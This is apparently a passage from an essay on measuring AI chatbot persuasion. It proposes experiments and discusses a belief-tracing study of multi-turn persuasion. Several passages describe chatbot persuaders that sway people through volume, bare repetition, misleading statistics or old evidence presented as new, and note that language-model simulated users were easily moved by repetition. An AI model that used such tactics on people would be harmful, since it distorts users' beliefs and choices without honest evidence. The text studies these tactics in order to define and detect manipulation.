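An experimenter could separate the effect of evidence from the effect of volume by varying them independently. A chatbot would give some participants three strong facts, others the same three plus seven irrelevant ones, and others the same three repeated in different words. A Bayesian who recognized that the added text contained no new evidence would respond alike in all three groups. If people changed their beliefs more in the groups with added text, the difference would measure how much of the chatbot's success depended on error.

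### Beliefs recorded turn by turn

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* reports experiments in which people rated a proposition from 0 to 100 after every message from an AI persuader. Unlike ratings taken only before and after a conversation, these can show when someone changed her mind. The researchers sorted 84 of the conversations into two groups. In 44, the person hardly moved, ending about 4 points closer to the AI's side. In the other 40, she ended about 44 points closer, typically after a large early jump and a partial drift back.

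A jump that partly reverses looks like the excess movement in Augenblick and Rabin's forecasters, and ratings after every message are the kind of data their test needs. But this experiment's design would bias the test. The AI argued for the proposition if the person started at 50 or below and against it if she started higher, so it always pushed people towards the middle. The test counts any average movement from the starting belief towards the middle as an error, so successful persuasion would have produced excess movement almost automatically.

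One could defend that result on the grounds that a strategic Bayesian who knew the rule would expect to hear the other side whatever the truth was, so would not move towards it on average. But participants didn't know the rule, and a literal Bayesian who found the arguments strong would also have moved. To test how people weigh arguments, the experimenters would have to choose the AI's side at random and use propositions that turn out true or false. They also warn that asking for a rating after every message may encourage people to keep their answers stable, which would hide some movement.

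The researchers built their simulated listener to reproduce these paths. It breaks each message into separate claims, adjusts a network of related beliefs and then writes a reply. For comparison, they had ordinary language models play the listener, and these were surprisingly easy to convince. A persuader that only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false" moved the ordinary models more than GPT-5's arguments did. GPT-5 moved the listener with explicit beliefs more than the repetition did.

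The choice of simulated user can change how a developer ranks chatbots by influence. Of six persuaders, one that merely repeated itself ranked first or second with ordinary language models as the users and last with the structured listener. A Bayesian would ignore bare repetition, so the ordinary models are poor stand-ins for a Bayesian as well as poor imitations of people. The evidence that the structured listener is more human is weaker. A language model judged the listener's conversations about as human-like as real ones, but the listener predicted particular people's beliefs only very slightly better than the other simulations did.

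### A trial that would separate the definitions

An experiment could show how often the definitions disagree about real conversations by using questions like the warranty one, where a tester can calculate the right answer. Participants, whose machines would have different signs of failure, would first say what a failure would cost them. Chatbots would then try to sell them the warranty. Some would explain the evidence openly, some would use the "8 in 10" sentence, and some would repeat old evidence as though it were new. Participants would estimate the risk of failure after each message.

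The Bayesian outcome test needs only these answers, the participants' choices and a way to check how much they trusted the chatbot. To test the bypassing view, the experimenters would also have to tell participants how the chatbot had chosen its words, then ask whether they still wanted the warranty and whether they objected to the method. A customer who corrected an estimate because of repeated evidence might still want the warranty and also object to the method.

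If the people who objected were nearly always the people whose estimates were wrong, either definition would give a developer much the same result. If many people objected to influence that had left them with an accurate estimate, the developer would have to decide, on grounds other than the data, whether to forbid it.

The stakes would still be unrealistically low. Akbulut and colleagues used invented funds and supplements because it would be unethical to cause participants real harm, and Shen and colleagues avoided dangerous topics for the same reason. Shen and colleagues also measured beliefs only right after the conversation. A new trial could at least ask people again a month later. By then, a customer who had bought the warranty out of a passing fear might answer differently from one who had learned something about her machine.
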